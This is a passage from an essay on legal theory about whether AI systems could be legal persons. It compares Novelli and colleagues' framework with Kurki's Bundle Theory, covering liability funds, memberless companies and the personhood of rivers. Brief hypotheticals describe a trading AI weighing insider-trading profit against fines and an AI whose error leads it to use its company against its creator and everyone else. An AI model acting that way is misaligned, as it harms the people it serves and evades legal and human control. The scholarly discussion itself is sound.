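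Martin also objects that the framework doesn't say what protection AI systems should have from mistreatment. He thinks it would be deeply immoral to bar a system that could feel joy and suffering from ever having equal protection or asserting a right not to be deleted. He accepts that nothing in the framework rules out such protection. Sentience is among the background reasons that Novelli and colleagues allow, and it could support a purely protective status. In *AI as Legal Persons*, they add that if some AI systems were sentient, there would be an argument for extending animal protection rules to them. Martin is right that they give the subject little space.

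Part of Martin's concern rests on a misreading. Novelli and colleagues describe general personality as covering at least the "patrimonial domain", which Martin takes as a reference to the Roman law on slaves. In their article, "patrimonial" means "concerning assets". Martin's worry about the Roman parallel applies better to Mocanu's proposal, because she compares AI systems with Roman slaves who managed money.

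### Legislatures, courts and the next twenty years

The 2021 article recommends that legislators decide whether AI systems become legal persons. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli and colleagues think courts are unlikely to make AI systems persons on their own. They cite Banteka's study of how US courts decide whether artificial entities are persons. The most common condition was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). AI systems have no such basis in statute. The right to sue normally follows from being a person, so it is circular for a court to treat it as a condition for personhood.

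Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor expect the first cases to concern liability, intellectual property and consumer protection, and expect judges to proceed case by case. Without legislation, AI systems might gain legal recognition only after exercising rights and filling social roles in practice for a long time, as companies did. In a version of the chapter co-written with the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, they add that some scholars think courts could act without legislation.

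Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor's technical forecast already looks too cautious. They expected the next five to twenty years to bring more specialised models and agents that made decisions in simulated environments, with rapid improvements soon levelling off. But by late 2026, AI agents often completed real software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their legal forecast has been more accurate so far. They expected the EU to make little progress towards AI personality, and it has since dropped even its proposal on AI liability.

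Elsewhere, the only formal grant of status they found was Saudi Arabia's decision in 2017 to give citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. They describe it as largely symbolic, with no concrete effect on the enforcement of rights. At least one US state, Utah, bars state officials from giving AI legal personhood. Martin notes that an animal rights group has challenged the law. The ban clearly excludes general personality, but it would stop Utah from placing a single legal duty on an AI system only if having one duty is enough to make something a person.

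## Where the framework agrees with Kurki and where it differs

Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, calls his version of the bundle view the Bundle Theory. He presented it in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), which includes the chapter "The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences", and developed it further in *Legal Personhood* (2023).

Kurki, like Novelli and colleagues, thinks that personality is a cluster of legal positions and that something can be a person for some purposes but not others. They all want to give the debate about AI a structure, and none of them argues that any AI system should now be a person. The 2021 article describes Kurki's theory as a "slightly different reading" of the cluster idea.

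### Kurki's case against the Orthodox View

Most lawyers say that a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View. His main argument against it is that the following three claims cannot all be true:

1. Anything that holds a legal right is a legal person.
2. Animals hold legal rights, and so did slaves in the United States.
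3. Animals are not legal persons, and slaves were not.

The second claim depends on what a right is. On the interest theory, someone has a right if another person's duty serves their interests, so a law against beating dogs gives dogs a right. On the will theory, someone has a right if they control another person's duty, as a lender does by demanding repayment or cancelling the debt. Dogs cannot do this, but American slaves could appeal against criminal convictions, which Kurki counts as a right even on the will theory. He therefore rejects the first claim.

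Someone who thinks animals should be persons might prefer to give up the third claim. *Animals, slaves, and beyond* (Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu, 2021) examines the role of values in these starting beliefs. Kurki's argument is only as strong as the ordinary beliefs he relies on, although few people would want to say that slaves were legal persons all along.

Kurki also criticizes other versions of the Orthodox View. In 2014 a New York court refused to give chimpanzees the rights of persons because they could not bear duties, but Kurki points out that infants cannot bear duties either. To challenge the version that requires only a capacity for rights, he imagines Solveig, who can own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. He thinks it would be strange to call her a legal person.

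This example is less convincing. A company can also own property and make contracts, and its owners may dissolve it without committing homicide. Solveig's case seems strange mainly because she is human. Under the framework, she has general personality but lacks much of the status that humans normally have.

Kurki replaces the Orthodox View with a list of what he calls the incidents of legal personhood. A newborn baby has the passive incidents. The law protects her life, liberty and body, and nobody can own her. She can own property and benefit from contracts. If someone injures her, the law can recognise the harm and treat her as the victim of a crime, and a representative can sue in her name. An adult also has the active incidents, so she can exercise her rights without a representative and is legally responsible for what she does.

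Humans and companies have all or most of these incidents, but something with fewer can still be a person for limited purposes. There is no exact threshold. Something can also be neither a person nor a thing that someone can own. For example, medieval outlaws lost their rights, but nobody could own them.

Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham* (2021), thinks a simpler theory can explain the same beliefs. He defines a legal person as anything with fundamental rights, meaning strong protections for its basic interests that it or its representative can enforce in court. Under this definition, animals are not persons because they have only weak rights. His definition is simpler than a list of incidents, although it already contains several of them. He also sets duties aside, which makes his theory less useful for AI systems, since Novelli's proposed AI persons would have mainly duties.

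### Platforms and two scales for AI

Kurki distinguishes a legal person from a legal platform, which is a named, integrated set of legal positions. For example, if Mary sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., she then has two platforms. She can lose her house if she signs a bad contract in her own name, but if she signs it for Mary Inc., the company's creditors normally cannot take the house. Mary makes the decisions in both cases, and nobody new has come into existence.

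Writers on AI often ask whether the law should treat a system as a tool, a representative or a person. Kurki thinks this question combines two separate matters, and he gives each its own scale.

| Level | Separateness: whose assets and debts? | Independency: whose decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unity: the AI has no assets or debts apart from its owner's | Assimilation: the law treats the AI's acts as the owner's |
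| 2 | Partial separation: the AI controls a partly separate platform, which the owner can revoke | Dependency: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards |
| 3 | Total separation: the AI controls a completely separate platform, which nobody can revoke | Independency: nobody supervises the AI's transactions |

One scale would not be enough, because a person's platform can be separate from someone else's even though the person is not independent. In countries where minors can own property, for example, a father's creditors cannot take his teenage daughter's savings, but he has some control over how she spends them. A bank's trading software is at the first level on both scales, because it trades in the bank's name and with the bank's money.

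In 2023, Kurki added a third scale, for responsibility. At one end, the law treats whatever the AI does as the owner's act. In the middle, the AI is responsible in some cases, and at the far end, in almost all.

He thinks punishing an AI could make sense even if it felt nothing. His example is a trading system that weighs the likely profit from insider trading against the fines and the chance of getting caught. Larger fines could change its decision. So could the threat of disabling it, since it could then no longer pursue its goals. Punishment works only on systems that take legal penalties into account, and fines work only if the system has money.

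### One right or many

Kurki imagines a country where people come to think that humanoid household robots feel pain and worry about cruelty to them. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act banning some of the worst treatment. If the robots matter for their own sake, they now have rights. Kurki doubts that they are persons, because animals have similar rights and are not persons. He would probably call them persons if nobody could own them and trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

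Under the framework, this one protection makes the robots legal subjects but does not give them general personality. Kurki therefore agrees with Novelli and colleagues about the robots' legal situation and disagrees only about what to call it. In the 2021 article, Novelli and colleagues call legal subjectivity the thinnest notion of personality, which sounds like the Orthodox View, but their central notion is general personality.

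Even the difference in vocabulary has narrowed. In his 2023 book, Kurki uses "legal subject" for anything that holds rights or duties and reserves "legal person" for something that holds a much larger bundle of them. He calls this a partial compromise with the Orthodox View.

In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli and colleagues contrast a singularist view, which holds that one right or duty is enough for personhood, with a cluster view, which requires a large collection of rights and duties. They cite Kurki's objection that the singularist view conflicts with common beliefs because it counts fetuses, trees and rivers that the law protects as persons. Kurki's view differs more seriously from Novelli's doctoral thesis, because the thesis comes close to the Orthodox View.

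The choice of view also affects what people argue about. A singularist asks whether an AI system is enough like, for instance, an animal to deserve a particular protection. Someone who holds the cluster view asks whether it should have most of the rights and duties that a human or a company has. Novelli and colleagues think the debate moves towards the cluster question when people are optimistic about the technology and towards the singularist question when they are sceptical.

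The label can also have legal effects if a statute uses it, as Utah's ban on AI personhood does. But some apparent disputes about personhood are about whether a machine has any rights at all. A Virginia statute gives delivery robots on pavements "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel takes this literally. Kurki thinks it may just be shorthand for applying the rules for pedestrians to robots, and he notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. If Gunkel is right, the robots are legal subjects, but Kurki still would not call them persons, because a driver who ran one over would presumably compensate its owner.

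### The purchasing agent and the Roman slave

The framework also differs from Kurki on money. Novelli and colleagues think a transition to full personality may be possible once liability is limited to the committed fund, as it would be under a cap for the furniture workshop's purchasing agent.

Without a cap, the agent is at the first level on both of Kurki's scales, like the bank's trading software. If the law treated the agent as the workshop's representative, it would move to dependency, because the workshop might not have to pay for an order that exceeded the agent's authority, such as the one for oak. Capping the workshop's liability at the fund moves the agent to partial separation. It is only partial because the workshop still owns the fund and can end the arrangement.

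Kurki compares this kind of arrangement to the Roman peculium, a fund that a master could let his slave manage. The slave used it to trade and make contracts, but the master owned whatever the slave acquired and could take the fund back whenever he liked. The master's liability to the slave's creditors was limited to the value of the fund. Kurki thinks an AI that ran a bank's subsidiary would be in much the same position. The subsidiary would be an extension of the bank's personhood, and the AI would not be a person in its own right. Children are different because a guardian can supervise a child's property but cannot simply take it.

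Kurki's view seems better on this point. The workshop can close the fund and replace the agent, so a cap on its liability does not show that the agent has become more than a convenient way for the workshop to trade. The 2021 article's condition does not cover whether the owner can take the resources back. If it also required the owner to give up that power, the two accounts would be much closer.

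But Kurki's view has an awkward consequence for one-person companies. In 2019 he said that they are not legal persons, only extra platforms for their owners. Most lawyers would say that they are legal persons, and elsewhere Kurki uses such common beliefs as evidence. His 2023 book lists them among artificial persons, but it still describes one such company, Mary Inc., as a second legal mask for its owner, Mary.

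Kurki also considers an AI that nobody could replace, using a scenario by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern:

1. Someone founds a limited liability company in the United States. The founding agreement says that the company has no board and will take whatever legal actions an AI system determines. Bayern thinks this is possible because a contract can make legal consequences depend on almost anything, including the temperature on a given day.
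2. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.
3. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act allows a company to exist without members for only ninety days. Bayern argues that the founding agreement can waive this limit.
4. The company then continues indefinitely under the AI's control.

Kurki does not examine whether American law permits this. If it does, he thinks the AI would be a legal person. He compares the AI to a slave who gained irrevocable control of a company called Mary Inc. She could not marry under that name, but she would be an unusual kind of person.

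Novelli and colleagues also mention a company without members, under German law, but they list it among the ways to avoid giving personality to an AI system. Of these two arrangements, they see a possible transition to personality only in the capped fund, while Kurki sees personhood only in the ownerless company. In the company case, they seem to ask which entity the law names as the holder of the rights, which is the company. Kurki asks who controls the rights and whether anyone can take that control away.

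### Limits on what a legislature can do

Some legalists think a legislature can make anything a legal person. Kurki offers the sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022 as a counterexample. It is hard to understand what a law making that sip a legal person would mean. If so, there are some limits on what can be a legal person, and the disagreement is about where they lie.

Kurki limits passive personhood to things that can hold claim-rights, which are rights that match someone else's duty. In his 2019 chapter he says that this normally requires ultimate value, which means mattering for its own sake. He thinks people and animals have ultimate value but idols and rivers don't, so no legislature can make an idol or a river a person. New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017, and in *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022) Kurki asks whether a river can actually be a person.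 He doesn't deny that such laws are valid, but he thinks legal scholars may explain them without treating the river as a person, just as they may explain companies as groups of people.

The legal theorist Raimo Siltala disagrees, arguing in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas* (2021), a review of Kurki's 2019 book, that a sacred rock could be a legal person if a priesthood spoke for it. Kurki answers that the priests' duties may make sense only if one imagines that the rock has a will, but that someone analysing the law from outside need not accept that it does.

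Novelli and colleagues are closer to Siltala here, since they are pluralists who leave the conditions for personality to each legal system. On their account, a river may have rights to the extent that the legal system assumes it has interests, whereas Kurki requires the interests to be real. This difference matters for a river, at least in theory, though people would have to act on its behalf under either account.

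The difference is smaller for commercial AI, because Kurki makes an exception for administrators. Suppose a foundation exists to preserve an old manuscript and an AI does all its work. The humans who set up the foundation gave it its purpose. The AI may not care about the manuscript, but as administrator it has an interest in nobody interfering. It can therefore hold claim-rights in that role, and it loses them if the foundation replaces it.

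The exception also covers businesses. In one example, a property tycoon whom nobody will deal with creates AI Inc. to promote business in a district where he owns land, and gives up control of the company. If Elisabeth owes AI Inc. 5,000 dollars under a contract, she does not owe the money to the tycoon, because he has no more claim to it than any other landowner in the district.

Kurki also considers a case where a programming error leads an AI like this to use its company in a way that harms its creator and everyone else. The AI no longer serves any human purpose and has no ultimate value. He would still call it a person as long as the law recognised its contracts, because a contractual duty has to be owed to someone and there is nobody else it could be owed to. He adds that the legal system would probably be making a moral mistake. This concession considerably weakens his requirement of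 ultimate value. If recognising an AI's contracts is enough here, a legislature can make a trading system a person after all, and the requirement mainly excludes things that cannot act, such as rivers and idols.

### What holds the bundle together

Siltala also objects that Kurki never explains what we need the concept of legal personhood for. He would rather examine the specific rights and duties that the law gives to each kind of entity. This objection is a problem for the framework too, because if a legislator can list all of a purchasing agent's rights and duties, it isn't obvious what she adds by calling it a person.

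Kurki's 2023 book does not reply to this objection directly, but it discusses how lawyers use the concept. Some legal terms allow them to draw further conclusions. For example, if a house is a protected building, nobody may tear it down. Kurki thinks "legal person" mostly doesn't work like this, because lawyers first find out what rights and duties something has and then conclude whether it is a person. Narrower categories such as "natural person" and "limited liability company" do allow further conclusions, because each comes with a known set of incidents.

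These categories are very similar to the framework's personality statuses. Novelli and colleagues also treat general personality as a source of further conclusions. The disagreement here is limited too, because general personality mostly concerns private law, where Kurki accepts that the idea of a capacity for rights is useful.

That still leaves the question of why these particular incidents belong together. Part of Kurki's answer is that some depend on others. An owner who cannot go to court has little protection against theft, and an AI system cannot pay compensation unless it can own something. But this does not explain why a system should have any of these incidents, or why being impossible to own is on the same list as criminal responsibility.

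The framework's background reasons are meant to answer this. A legislator who wants to protect the purchasing agent's suppliers has a reason to let the agent own a fund, make contracts and be sued, but no reason to protect its life or forbid the workshop to own it. If she wanted to protect a robot that could suffer, she would choose almost the opposite bundle. Kurki also discusses such reasons, in separate parts of his chapter on AI that cover the value of AI systems, their responsibility and their role in commerce. However, he separates the reasons for making something a person from the question of what a person is, while Novelli and colleagues include those reasons in their account of the concept.

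Kurki's 2023 book cites Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor's 2021 article in four footnotes and does not criticise it. He takes the words "thin" and "thick" from the article and mentions its three questions about personality alongside four of his own. He calls its pluralism "reasons-pluralism" because he uses "pluralism" for the view that legal personhood is a different concept from personhood in general.

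The two accounts would work well together. A legislator with only Kurki's list would not know which incidents to choose for the purchasing agent. If she had only the framework's background reasons, she might provide a fund but forget to provide for lawsuits against the agent.
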